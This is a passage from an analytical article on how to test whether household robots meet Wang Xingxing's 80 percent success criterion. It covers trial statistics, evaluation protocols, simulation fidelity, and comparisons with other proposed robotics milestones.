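The company trained π0.7 on instructions that can include, besides the name of the task, a detailed description of the steps, a computer-generated picture of how the scene should look after the next step, and notes about the recording the model is learning from. This helps the model learn from mixed data and combine skills from different recordings. If it has learned to open drawers and to pick up vegetables, a picture of a potato in an open drawer can show it how to combine the two skills.

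The clearest measurement is the shirt-folding test described earlier, in which π0.7 did about as well as expert human operators on a robot that was new to the model. Its 80 percent success rate happens to match Wang's figure. Many people would call that result generalization, but the test covered only shirt folding, and the robot consisted of two arms.

Taken at face value, the company's overall figures for π0.7, 60 to 80 percent on new tasks and more than 90 percent on many familiar ones, are close to the threshold. If a robot succeeded at 90 percent of familiar tasks and 70 percent of new ones, and a family asked for equal numbers of each, it would score 80 percent. But the comparison is weak because the company chose new tasks that the robot could physically do and that resembled things in its training data. Success also depended on how much people explained, as it did with the air fryer.

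Results from simulated kitchens are less encouraging. In RoboCasa365, GR00T N1.5 did less than half as well on longer tasks missing from its pretraining data as on those included in it. It was a weaker model and had no coach. But much of the difficulty came from the tasks being new, because its success rate on the missing tasks rose almost tenfold after engineers trained it on recordings of them.

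Robots therefore seem to have much more trouble with new chores than with new homes. Leaving all recordings of the test home out of training made little difference to how well π0.5 and Helix 2.5 performed. The tests covered here include no comparable result for leaving out recordings of the chore. Wang's criterion requires a new place but allows familiar tasks, so a company may be able to meet it by training a robot on a long list of chores in many homes, even if the robot still can't do new chores.

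The tests differ in what was new and in what counted as success, so their percentages do not form a ranking.

| Test | New home | New objects | New task | Humanoid | Scoring | Trials and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, cleaning (April 2025) | yes | new items of familiar kinds | no | no, wheeled | subtask score | 83% |
| π0.5, objects into a drawer (April 2025) | yes | yes, including new kinds | no | no, wheeled | subtask score | 94% |
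| π0.7, folding shirts (April 2026) | not the aim of the test | not the aim of the test | no, but new for that robot | no, two arms | whole task | 80% |
| ACT-2, folding clothes (July 2026) | yes | yes | no | no, wheeled | each garment | 778 of 785 (99.1%) |
| Helix 2.5, three chores (September 2026) | yes | yes | no | yes | whole task | 237 of 420 (56%) |
| ACT-2, customers' laundry (autumn 2026) | yes | yes, the residents' own | no | no, wheeled | working time without remote control | 121 jobs (99.8% of the time) |

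## How a test could show that the threshold was met

To check a robot against Wang's criterion, a tester has to express the criterion as a number that trials can estimate. For the single 80 percent test, the natural choice is the robot's average success rate over all the homes and tasks that count. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a robot's performance in much the same way, as an average over the range of real environments in which someone wants to evaluate it. For the double 80 percent test, the tester needs the robot's success rate in each home, and then the share of homes where that rate is at least 80 percent.

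Both definitions refer to true success rates, meaning the rates the robot would settle at if the trials went on indefinitely. A real test has to estimate them from a limited number of trials.

### Why the single and double tests can disagree

A robot can pass either test and fail the other. The table gives the true success rates of four imaginary robots, each in 100 homes.

| Success rates in 100 homes | Average | Homes at 80% or more | Single test | Double test |
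|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% in 60 homes, 50% in 40 | 80% | 60% | pass | fail |
| 79% in 90 homes, 100% in 10 | 81% | 10% | pass | fail |
| 80% in 80 homes, 0% in 20 | 64% | 80% | fail | pass |
| 85% in all 100 homes | 85% | 100% | pass | pass |

The robot that averages 64 percent might be unable to get over a doorstep, so it works in most homes and is useless in the rest. No robot that passes the double test can have a lower average (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). Any robot that averages 96 percent or more must pass the double test, because a robot that reached 80 percent in fewer than 80 homes would average below 96 percent, even with perfect scores in those homes and almost 80 percent in all the others.

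The double test is closer to what a buyer wants to know, because a buyer gains nothing from the robot's success in someone else's home. But it counts 79 percent as a failure and 80 percent as a success, a difference no family would notice. A company could report results on both measures from the same trials.

### The margin of error

Small tests can be badly misleading. A robot with a true success rate of 70 percent has a 24 percent chance of completing at least 16 of 20 trials, which would look like a pass. Robotics researchers usually run 10 to 60 trials and often don't report the statistical validity of their comparisons, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026). In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robots with fingered hands. Only 70 gave the number of trials behind a success rate, and although 98 papers defined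 success, no two definitions were the same.

Statisticians usually express the uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. According to a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), 8 successes in 10 trials give an interval from 49 to 94 percent. Even 10 out of 10 gives a lower limit of only 72 percent, which would not establish that a robot had reached Wang's threshold. *Physical AI* reports a lower limit of 83.2 percent for 20 out of 20, which would be just enough to show that the threshold was met.

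Figure's test in 30 homes was much larger. For a success rate p measured in n independent trials, the interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 237 successes in 420 trials, that gives 56 percent, with a range of about 52 to 61 percent.

But the trials were probably not independent. If a bedroom has a narrow gap beside the bed, the robot will have trouble with it every time, so the tester learns less from a second trial there than from a trial in another home. *Physical AI* warns that trials can also resemble each other because they share an operator or the robot has been running continuously. If someone knocks a camera out of line in the morning, it could spoil every trial until evening.

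Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which the resemblance increases the variance of the estimate. With m trials in each home, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same home. If ρ is 0, the home makes no difference. If ρ is 1, every trial in a home has the same result and Figure's 420 trials contain only as much information as 30.

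If Figure ran 14 trials in each home and ρ was 0.2, the design effect would be 3.6. The 420 trials would then give about as much information as 117 independent ones, and the range would widen to about 47 to 65 percent. At an average success rate of 56 percent, a ρ of 0.2 implies a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points in the homes' true rates, so rates of 35 percent and 75 percent would both be common.

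The value of 0.2 for ρ is an assumption, but the robot succeeded at least once in every home, which gives a little evidence about the true value. Under a standard statistical model of how success rates vary between homes, about three of the 30 homes would have no successes if ρ were 0.5, compared with usually none or one if ρ were 0.2. Figure could settle the question by publishing the number of successes in each home.

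The interval describes homes like the ones Figure rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. A random selection of homes might give a very different rate, and no formula can correct for how Figure chose its homes.

### How many homes a test needs

To show that a robot beats 80 percent, it isn't enough for it to score 81. The usual approach is to set the pass mark so high that a robot with a true rate of exactly 80 percent would reach it in only 5 percent of tests. The tester then chooses enough trials to give a better robot a good chance of passing, commonly 80 percent. (Statisticians call this chance the power of the test, and it has nothing to do with Wang's figure.) For a robot with true rate p, the number of independent trials is approximately

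n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.8)]².

The last column of the table accounts for correlation between trials in the same home, again assuming 14 trials per home and a ρ of 0.2.

| Robot's true success rate | Independent trials needed | Homes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | about 2,410 | about 620 |
| 85% | about 370 | about 95 |
| 90% | about 83 | about 22 |

A robot that only just exceeds the threshold is hard to certify. If its true success rate is 85 percent, the test needs about 1,330 trials in 95 homes, and the robot must complete about 1,110 of those trials, or 83.4 percent, to pass.

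A large company could run 1,330 trials. Figure ran 840 in its 30 homes, counting both models. If each trial took 20 minutes, including the time to mess up the room again, one robot would need about eleven 40-hour weeks to complete all 1,330.

Extra trials in the same homes are a poor substitute for more homes. With five trials per home, the tester would need 133 homes to certify the 85 percent robot. With 14 trials per home, the tester would need 95 homes, and even with thousands, at least 74. Thirty homes with 14 trials each would be enough only for a robot with a true rate of about 89 percent or higher.

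Comparing two robots takes more trials than comparing one robot with a fixed mark, because both measurements are uncertain. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a success rate of 60 percent from one of 70 percent takes about 356 independent trials of each model. Many published comparisons between robot models would need ten times as many trials to have the same chance of error.

### Judging each home separately

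The double test is harder to run because the tester has to reach a verdict on every home. The table shows how often a robot would get the 12 successes it needs in a home with 14 trials.

| Robot's true success rate in the home | Chance of at least 12 successes in 14 trials |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 85% | 65% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 95% | 97% |

A robot that exactly meets the standard in a home would fail the test there more often than pass it. A robot with a true success rate of 85 percent in every home meets the standard everywhere but would appear to do so in only about 65 percent of homes, so it would fail a simple count. A robot can also wrongly appear to meet the standard, as one with a true rate of 75 percent everywhere would in 28 percent of homes.

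More trials in each home would reduce these errors. If the true success rate in a home is 90 percent, the tester needs about 83 trials to show that it is above 80 percent. By the same formula, if 90 percent of all homes would pass, the tester needs 83 homes to show that the share is above 80 percent. Running 83 trials in each of 83 homes makes almost 6,900 trials, and the true requirement is higher because even 83 trials would misjudge some homes.

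A statistician could use fewer trials in each home by estimating how much the true success rates vary across homes, without judging whether any particular home passes. If a robot has a true rate of 85 percent everywhere, chance alone will spread its scores in 14 trials with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the scores vary by about that much, the homes are probably equally hard for the robot, but if they vary by much more, some homes are harder than others. But this method has to assume a shape for the distribution of true rates, and the answer could depend heavily on that assumption if many homes are close to 80 percent.

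If Wang's 80 percent means the share of kinds of task that the robot can do reliably, the tester must judge each kind separately. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials to draw conclusions about a single task, because ten trials leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50 percent. Testing 20 kinds of task would therefore take at least 2,000 trials, before accounting for differences between homes.

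### Stopping early

A tester who plans to visit 95 homes may be able to stop early, because some methods allow for repeated checking of the results. With an ordinary test, it would be wrong to keep checking and stop as soon as the result looked good, because each check gives a mediocre robot another chance to pass by luck.

Snyder and colleagues designed a test for comparing a new model with an old one. The tester keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the tester multiplies the score by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old models' results on a scale from 0 to 1. The number ξ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly one pair of trials can change the score, and the tester has to set it before seeing that pair's results. The tester can stop and declare an improvement once the score reaches 20, because the score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever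 getting that high if the new model is no better than the old one. On data from earlier robot evaluations, the method needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than tests of a fixed size.

With a small change, the method would suit Wang's single test. The tester replaces the old model's result with 0.8 and updates the score once for each home, using the robot's success rate there. With ξ at 1, the score is multiplied by 1.2 if the robot completes everything in a home and by 0.7 if it completes half. A robot that never failed would pass after 17 homes. Trials in one home resemble each other, but this doesn't invalidate the result because each home counts as a single observation. The tester still has to choose the homes at random.

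Snyder and colleagues also found that scoring with partial credit distinguishes two models faster than counting only whole successes. Engineers could use partial credit to decide which model to enter for the test, but partial credit can't show that the model passes if Wang's 80 percent refers to whole tasks.

### A protocol

In a convincing test, a judge with no stake in the company would draw homes at random from a large pool and keep the addresses secret until the day of the test. Since residents have to agree, the pool would consist of volunteers, who may be tidier than most people or fonder of gadgets. The judge could compare their homes with official housing statistics to check that they include enough small flats, stairs, children and pets. A home should stay in the sample even if the robot cannot get through the door.

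The judge would also set the tasks, their weights, time limits and conditions for success beforehand. The tasks could come from the residents' early requests. A company could run thousands of trials of three chores and measure the success rate on those chores very precisely, but learn nothing about the success rate on a fourth. If the judge draws the tasks at random from a longer list, the margin of error must account for the random choice of tasks as well as the choice of homes.

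The company would then have to stop changing the robot. Figure followed this rule and did not use results from the 30 homes to choose its models, according to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*. A test of Wang's criterion should also require one system for all the tasks, since an owner won't load a different model for each one. The rule should cover settings as well as the model. *Physical AI* points out that changing how often the controller issues commands, or how much of its past observations it uses, changes the system being tested.

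In each home, a skilled operator should also attempt the same tasks with the same robot by remote control, seeing only what its cameras show. If the operator completes 95 percent and the model 70, the robot's body is good enough and the model is the limitation. If the operator also completes only 70 percent, a better model may not be enough to reach 80. Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test included such a comparison. Tasks the operator cannot complete should still count as failures under Wang's criterion.

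The operator would also make blind scoring possible, because judges could watch videos of the finished rooms without knowing whether a model or a person had controlled the robot. They might guess from the robot's movements if they saw the whole trial, so it would be better to show them the result first and use the rest of the video only to check whether the robot damaged anything, how long it took and whether it had help.

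The judge should publicly register the test plan and publish every trial, including any that someone stopped. Otherwise, a company could repeat the test until its robot passed. A robot with a true success rate of exactly 80 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing any one test, but a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten.

Figure has published more than most companies, but the four hours of video that Adcock posted probably don't include every trial. In one of the videos, trials take more than five minutes each. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last over seven hours.

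### Shared tests on real robots

Universities already run tests that no single company controls. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of seven institutions that all use the same kind of robot arm on a movable table. An evaluator requests two models from a central server, arranges a scene and makes up a task. The evaluator runs both models from nearly the same starting position, without knowing which they are, then gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why. The models run on remote computers, so the evaluator sees only two network addresses.

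The network collected 612 of these comparisons between seven models. To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the remaining five models on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The ranking from the paired comparisons came closer to the full results than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 standard tasks and 44 trials for each model. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

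| | Figure's 30-home test | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Places | homes that the company rented | scenes that evaluators arranged at seven institutions |
| Tasks | three chores that the company chose | whatever each evaluator chose |
| Robot | a humanoid | one arm with a gripper |
| Scoring | whole tasks, blind | progress and preference, blind |
| Result | a success rate | a ranking |

RoboArena is close to the protocol above in its independence and variety, but it ranks models against each other, so it can't show that a robot has reached a threshold. The best of seven models could still fail most of what a family asks for. Evaluators also choose the tasks, which can become harder as the models improve. Atreya and colleagues consider this an advantage, and for a ranking it is. With a fixed pass mark, however, harder tasks could keep a model's score at 60 percent for years while the model steadily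 improved.

Two other features would be worth copying. Before a new model joins the network, a trained evaluator tries it out, ready to intervene if it does something dangerous. Tests in strangers' homes would need at least that much care. Evaluators earn a credit for each comparison they run and can spend it on having their own models tested elsewhere. Robot companies could similarly share the cost of testing in 95 homes by judging one another's machines. Atreya and colleagues have not studied what happens if an evaluator deliberately gives false scores, and rival companies would have more reason than universities to do that.

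### How well simulations predict real results

A simulator could run a million trials overnight, which would remove most of the margin of error. The trials would help only if success in the simulator predicted success in a real home.

*MolmoB0T* (2026) allows a rough check. Its researchers trained a model called MolmoBot entirely in simulation, then tested it and other models on real robot arms, with 120 pick-and-place trials per model in four real settings. They also tested the models in simulated houses not in the training data, with about 1,000 trials for each of seven tests.

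| Model | Average success in simulation | Success with real arms |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | 64.1% | 79.2% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| π0.5 | 10.0% | 39.2% |

The simulator ranked the three models correctly but predicted their success rates poorly. All three did better in reality, by 5 to 29 percentage points. This is partly because the tasks did not match exactly. Another likely reason is that π0.5 had learned from real camera images, which look different from the simulator's, while both MolmoBot models had trained on simulated images.

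MolmoBot's 79.2 percent also shows why small real-world tests can't establish whether a robot has reached 80 percent. Even if all 120 trials were independent, the margin of error would run from about 72 to 86 percent. The result also covers only picking things up and putting them down. In a separate test on real doors, a version of MolmoBot specialized for doors opened them in 2 of 9 trials, partly because of hardware faults.

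Mao and colleagues made a closer comparison with their benchmark RobotAgentBench. They modeled a real home in the simulator and tested three systems on matching tasks in the home and the simulator, with 30 trials of each task. The systems were Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which wrote programs to control the robot; InternVLA-A1.5, a VLA; and OpenWAM-Alpha, which is based on a world model. The scores below are averages out of 100 and include partial credit.

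| System | Single tasks, simulated | Single tasks, real | Open-ended requests, simulated | Open-ended requests, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 34.2 | 31.9 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | 8.5 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

Here average scores were slightly higher in simulation than in the real home, by no more than about four points, but the gap was larger on some kinds of task. InternVLA-A1.5 scored 42.7 in simulation on tasks with disturbances, such as a person moving the coffee machine, but only 30.0 in the real home. On open-ended requests, the two weaker systems ranked in the opposite order in the real home, though their scores were so low that this may be chance.

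These conditions favor a simulator, because the researchers had measured and photographed the home to build their copy. Nobody can do that for a home whose address is secret until the day of the test. All the scores were also far below 80. A simulator that gives roughly the right score for a robot that usually fails may be wrong about one that usually succeeds, if the remaining failures come from rare situations that are hard to simulate.

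Simulated trials can still reduce the number of real ones needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* aims to get a valid confidence interval from a few real trials and many simulated ones. The basic idea is to run some trials both in simulation and in reality, then use the difference to correct the simulated score. Suppose a robot scores 90 percent in 10,000 simulated homes, and the tester also tries it in the real versions of some of them. If it scores five points lower in those real homes than in their simulations, the corrected estimate is 85 percent.

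The reduction in real homes depends on how well the simulator predicts which homes will be difficult. If the correlation between simulated and real scores is r, and simulated trials cost almost nothing, the tester needs about 1 − r² times as many real homes. A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the number from 95 to about 49. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce it only to about 87, and the tester would still have to build digital copies of all 87 homes to avoid eight visits.

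## How the definition compares with other milestones

Checking whether a robot passes Wang's 80 percent test would require a long list of tasks and dozens of strangers' homes. Other people in robotics have proposed milestones that are easier to check, mostly because they cover less, and at least one that nobody could check.

### Wang He's 70 to 80 percent

The definition closest to Wang Xingxing's came from Wang He of Galbot, who spoke at the same forum on the same day. 吴 and colleagues quote him as saying, in rough translation, that the ChatGPT moment of embodied AI comes when a model can reach 70 to 80 percent success, zero-shot, on tasks that people need no special training to do. Someone with no professional skills must also be able to give the model very simple further training and get a high success rate in their own setting. Wang He expects this in 2028.

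The August wording doesn't specify what must be new to the robot. Wang He was clearer in July, when China Daily's *Humanoid robots close to 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026) reported the same percentages for tasks that models "have never been specifically trained for". Wang Xingxing instead requires a new place but lets the company train the robot on the chores beforehand. Robots seem to have much more trouble with new chores than with new homes, so Wang He's test is probably harder, despite its lower percentage.

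A robot trained on 200 chores in thousands of homes might pass Wang Xingxing's test but fail Wang He's if asked to do a chore outside the 200. A robot that picked up new chores easily, but only in Galbot's laboratory, could do the reverse, because Wang He's definition doesn't require an unfamiliar place. Still, Wang He seems to have many places in mind. *银河通用王鹤：中国人形机器人出货量占全球80%以上，2028年将迎行业“ChatGPT时刻”* (王, 2026) reports the view that a model can't support wide use unless it works zero-shot in the great majority of settings.

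Wang Xingxing's test doesn't include the requirement that ordinary users can train the robot. Cheng (2026), in *Is the frontier of humanoid robotics shifting from hardware to intelligence?*, describes how Galbot hopes to meet that requirement. A user films themselves doing the job with a wearable camera, and nobody has to label the video or steer the robot by remote control. According to the speech transcript on DoNews, the only training signal is how well the model predicts the video. Galbot's model predicts scenes and chooses movements together, so learning what should happen in a particular kitchen presumably helps it choose what to do there.

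This matters because families make the same requests repeatedly. Suppose a family makes ten requests a day, eight of them for the same daily chores, and the robot completes 75 percent of each kind. It fails 2.5 times a day on average. If training raises its success rate on the eight chores to 99 percent, it fails only about 0.6 times a day, even though it is no better at new tasks.

Wang Xingxing's test would not count that improvement. A tester could check Wang He's version by giving cameras to people who have never worked with robots and measuring the success rate before and after an afternoon of filming. But Wang He hasn't said how much filming is acceptable. The target is also unclear, since 吴 and colleagues quote "a high success rate" and the DoNews transcript has "100%". Galbot has a commercial interest in this part of the definition too, because Wang He presented the company's own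 training method, WAM-TTT, in the same speech.

### Agreement or slogan

The Next Web asked whether the two founders' similar percentages reflected real agreement among engineers or an industry talking point. The timing makes a talking point more plausible. Wang Xingxing gave the 80 percent figure at Hongqiao in November 2025, City News Service reported. In July 2026, Unitree's co-founder Chen Li repeated the double 80 percent test at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Wang He gave the 70 to 80 percent range at the same conference, according to 凤凰网's *银河通用王鹤：2028年有望迎来具身智能的“ChatGPT”时刻* (2026). Wang He had plenty of opportunity to hear Unitree's figure first, though that doesn't prove he borrowed it.

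Wang He's reason, given in July, was that 70 to 80 percent would match the conversational level language models had reached at the equivalent point. The analogy is weak because a user who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask again within seconds, but a robot that drops a bowl can't undo the damage.

Neither founder offered a calculation for the figure in these speeches, such as the failure rate at which owners stop using a robot. If engineers had worked out the figure, they could show one. The percentages also measure different things, so there is no obvious reason for them to match.

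The 80 percent figure therefore looks more like a convention than a finding. The founders' agreement on the underlying problem is more meaningful. Their companies can make robots do impressive things after enough practice, but both founders say the real breakthrough will be robots that succeed without it.

### A cup of coffee

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a much smaller test in interviews around the end of the 2000s. In its usual form, a machine has to enter an average American home and work out how to make coffee. It must find the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, add water and press the right buttons.

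The coffee-making test resembles Wang's own version from August 2025, in which the robot only had to fetch a bottle of water, and it is just as easy to judge. It is difficult because homes differ. One family has a capsule machine, another uses a paper filter and a kettle, and a third keeps the coffee in the freezer. If the job takes six steps, a robot needs to get each one right about 96 percent of the time to finish in four homes out of five.

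Wozniak's test has no success rate, however, so a company could pass it with a single successful attempt. As with the bottle of water, a robot built only for this task could also pass. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, warned in Scientific American that people who see a robot do one thing well wrongly assume it has a human's general competence.

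Galbot's demonstration at the July conference came fairly close to a coffee test. China Daily describes a robot that toasted bread and poured drinks while spectators moved the kettle, rearranged the cups and covered them with their hands. The robot still found everything and finished the task. But it was working at Galbot's own stand, presumably with a toaster and kettle the company had chosen, so the demonstration didn't test whether it could work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

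### Telling a robot's work from a person's

In May 2025, Jim Fan, a director of AI at Nvidia, proposed a "physical Turing test" at Sequoia Capital's event for AI founders and researchers (*AI Ascent 2025*, 2025). In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Fan began the talk by mentioning a blog post which said that machines had passed that test and nobody had noticed (transcript with Sequoia Capital, *The Physical Turing Test*, 2025). Fan later put the physical test in one sentence: "you cannot tell whether a human or a robot did the task" (humanoid.guide, *Jim Fan in Three Minutes*, 2026).

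The sentence is about the result, so the robot could be slow and look nothing like a person. A judge could walk into a tidied room and guess who tidied it. The test's difficulty depends on how much of the robot's work the judge sees.

A robot that only just met Wang's threshold could pass Fan's test for a single chore but fail it for a day's work. If the robot completes exactly 80 percent of its chores, its finished work looks just like a person's, and people never fail, a judge can identify it only by its unfinished chores. When half the chores are the robot's, a judge who answers "robot" whenever a chore is unfinished and "person" otherwise will be right 60 percent of the time. It would take about 150 such verdicts to distinguish that from guessing. But if the judge sees ten chores by the same worker, the robot will usually have failed at least one, and the judge will be right about 95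 percent of the time.

Fan's sentence also lacks a pass mark, an omission that has caused trouble with Turing's test. In *React to This (RTT)*, Zhang, Etesam and Lim (2025) recall that the chatbot Eugene Goostman was said to have passed in 2014 after it convinced 33 percent of the judges. They propose a more definite test for robots. A judge interacts with a robot for one minute, without relying on speech, and decides whether it is acting on its own or a person is operating it remotely. The robot's body can be the same in both cases, so the judge must decide by how it reacts. A robot could do very well on this test without being able to do practical tasks such as washing a cup.

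Fan's test is the most demanding about quality. Under Wang's test, a robot gets credit for a badly made bed if the rules count it as made, while Fan's judge may notice that no person would have left it like that. Fan's test can also penalize a robot for doing a job too well, because if every shirt has identical folds, the judge will probably guess that a robot folded them.

### Holson's list of hard chores

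The roboticist Benjie Holson thought the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games, where robots kickboxed, had little to do with what people want from robots. In September 2025 Holson published a rival list of 15 chores in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events. Holson looked for tasks beyond the competition's state of the art that needed more than the usual training method, in which people steer a robot through a short activity hundreds of times and a model learns to copy it. Robots trained this way had little sense of touch or force, and Holson estimated their precision at about one to three centimetres.

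Holson's rules specify several things that Wang has left open. The robot must work on its own, and the video must run at normal speed with no cuts. The robot may take up to ten times as long as Holson took. The first robot to do a task wins the medal. Holson is the judge and reserves the right to be arbitrary.

Physical Intelligence took up the challenge and published its results on 22 December 2025 in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*. It said it did so partly because someone else had chosen the tasks. It adapted a model based on its π0.6 to each task, usually with less than nine hours of new recordings.

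| Event | Hardest task the robots completed | Gold task they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | gold: go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | none |
| Laundry | silver: turn a sock inside out | hang up a dress shirt, because the gripper did not fit inside the sleeve |
| Tools | gold: use a key | none |
| Fingertips | silver: use a dog waste bag | peel an orange, which the robot could do only with a tool that the rules forbid |
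| Wet jobs | gold: wash a greasy pan | none |

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says the company completed 11 of the 15 tasks, a count that seems to include the orange. Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year to 18 months. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, a harder follow-up list, he still offers a medal for a stricter version of the key task, in which the robot must sort out keys dropped into one hand without using the other.

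Even with recordings of every task, the robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average, well short of 80 percent. They scored 72 percent for task progress, which gives partial credit. A comparison model without the company's robot pretraining never succeeded and scored 9 percent for progress.

Holson's rules don't penalize that kind of unreliability, because a medal takes only one good video, which shows that a chore is possible. A robot with a 52 percent success rate has an 89 percent chance of producing one within three attempts. Even a robot that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance if the company films 45 attempts.

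The list also doesn't require an unfamiliar setting. Holson told Scientific American that the robots' work was impressive but might not carry over to a different table, with different lighting and a different sock. Holson added that each step towards generalization seems to take about ten times as much data. Since the list is public, a company can collect recordings of each task before it films its entry.

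The follow-up list makes the chores harder. Tasks include cooking an egg sunny side up and sliding it onto a plate unbroken, and putting a cover on a duvet within 46 minutes. After readers complained that some robots only waved a sponge about, Holson added a large ketchup spill and required that no residue remain. The new bronze bed-making task has a top and bottom sheet, a comforter and decorative pillows. Figure's robot handled only a duvet and two pillows, but it made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A test that combined Holson's chores with Figure's homes would come much closer to Wang's criterion than either does alone.

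### Nvidia's announcement

In an NVIDIA press release on 5 January 2026, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "The ChatGPT moment for robotics is here." He credited models that understand the real world, reason and plan actions, and said they were making entirely new applications possible. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) had described the "ChatGPT moment for robotics" as something Huang was preparing for.

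Huang came closer to a definition in another statement that day. According to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), he said the moment is "when machines begin to understand, reason and act in the real world", and named robotaxis among the first to benefit. Because of the word "begin", no result in any home could prove him wrong, since even a robot vacuum cleaner steering around a chair has arguably begun to do this.

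Huang and Wang Xingxing use the same phrase for different things, so Wang Xingxing's statement seven months later that the moment was still years away doesn't strictly contradict Huang's. Huang's version also suits Nvidia, which sells the chips and software that robot companies use. Fan, who works for Huang, has compared the newest kind of robot model to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released more than three years before ChatGPT. 王 reports that Wang He made the same comparison in August. The GPT-2 comparison is a better guide to robots' current abilities than the press release.

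### Success rates or users

ChatGPT's own moment was defined by public adoption rather than a success rate. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said five days later that it had passed a million users. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Much of the capability already existed before the release, since developers had been able to pay for similar models for months, but the public noticed when anyone could try it for free on a web page.

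Some people define the "ChatGPT moment" for robots in the same way. China Daily's July report describes it as a sudden breakthrough that brings a niche technology to public awareness and lets ordinary people feel its practical value. The subheading attributes this idea to an executive, apparently Wang He, but the article presents it as the reporter's own explanation. Unitree's dancing robots may have achieved the public awareness at the 2025 Spring Festival Gala, but they did no practical work such as household chores, so the requirement of practical value is still unmet.

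Robots can't spread as fast as a website. Chinese companies shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly all of the world's total, according to The Next Web. At that rate, making 100 million would take about 1,250 years. Even if output doubled every year, it would take more than ten years.

A robot could therefore pass Wang's test and remain rare for a long time, partly because of its price. humanoid.guide reports that Walmart lists Unitree's G1 humanoid at $40,000. A robot that passed the test at that price and lasted five years would cost about $22 a day. If it attempted ten ten-minute chores a day and completed eight, the family would pay about $16 for each hour of work saved, not counting repairs or the work of dealing with the two failed chores. Some families would pay that, but many would not. Fan expects prices only to fall from here.

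Safety could slow the spread of humanoids more than price, because Wang's test doesn't cover it. Holson prefers robots on wheels because a humanoid needs a lot of energy to keep its balance and falls over if it loses power. Michael Dowling, a professor at the University of Regensburg, told the August conference that robots could not spread quickly without safety and ethics rules, as 宋 (2026) reported in *具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”何时到来？*. A robot could also pass the test but be too slow for time-sensitive chores such as making dinner.

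A company that could show 80 percent success in strangers' homes would still find it much easier to raise money for cheaper, safer and faster machines. ChatGPT was also unreliable when it appeared, and people used it anyway. But buyers and regulators will probably be less patient with robots, because a robot's mistakes can physically injure people.

Robots can also become widespread without passing the test. Robot vacuum cleaners did so long ago by doing only one job. According to 王, Galbot's robots work in nearly 100 Chinese pharmacies, where they have picked more than a million boxes of medicine, and around the clock at a plant of the battery maker CATL. Neither job requires them to work in an unfamiliar bedroom. Fortune (2026) reports that Deepak Pathak of the robot software company Skild and Stephanie Zhan of Sequoia expect robots to spread first in industry, hotels and hospitals, and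 only later in homes.

In homes, people can help remotely with chores the robot can't yet manage alone, so the owner still gets them done. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that the company 1X sells its NEO humanoid with remote supervision by its own staff for such chores. The paper grades the autonomy that home robots have reached so far as L2, "the task level", with remote operators handling what the robots can't.

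The cost of those operators falls gradually as the robots improve, with no sudden drop at 80 percent success. If robots need help 20 percent of the time, one operator can cover at most five of them, and if they need it 2 percent of the time, at most 50. On this path, robots could become common over many years without any single moment that people would compare to ChatGPT.

So far the evidence suggests that humanoid robots will spread before they pass Wang's test, since they already do paid work in pharmacies and factories but none has come near his threshold across a broad range of chores. Adoption is still tiny next to ChatGPT's, and 1X has not disclosed how many NEOs it has shipped. An investor might care most about adoption, but Wang's test is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a robot could help in their home without a stranger controlling it.

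### The tests compared

| Test | Setting | Tasks | Threshold | Help allowed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Xingxing, single 80 percent test (2025) | an unfamiliar place, such as a home | everyday tasks, with no list | about 80% of tasks | voice or text instructions | not named |
| Wang Xingxing, double 80 percent test (2026) | unfamiliar settings | no list | about 80% of tasks in about 80% of settings | voice or text instructions | not named |
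| Wang He (2026) | not specified | tasks that people need no special training to do | 70–80% zero-shot, then a high rate after simple training | training by an unskilled user, for the higher rate only | not named |
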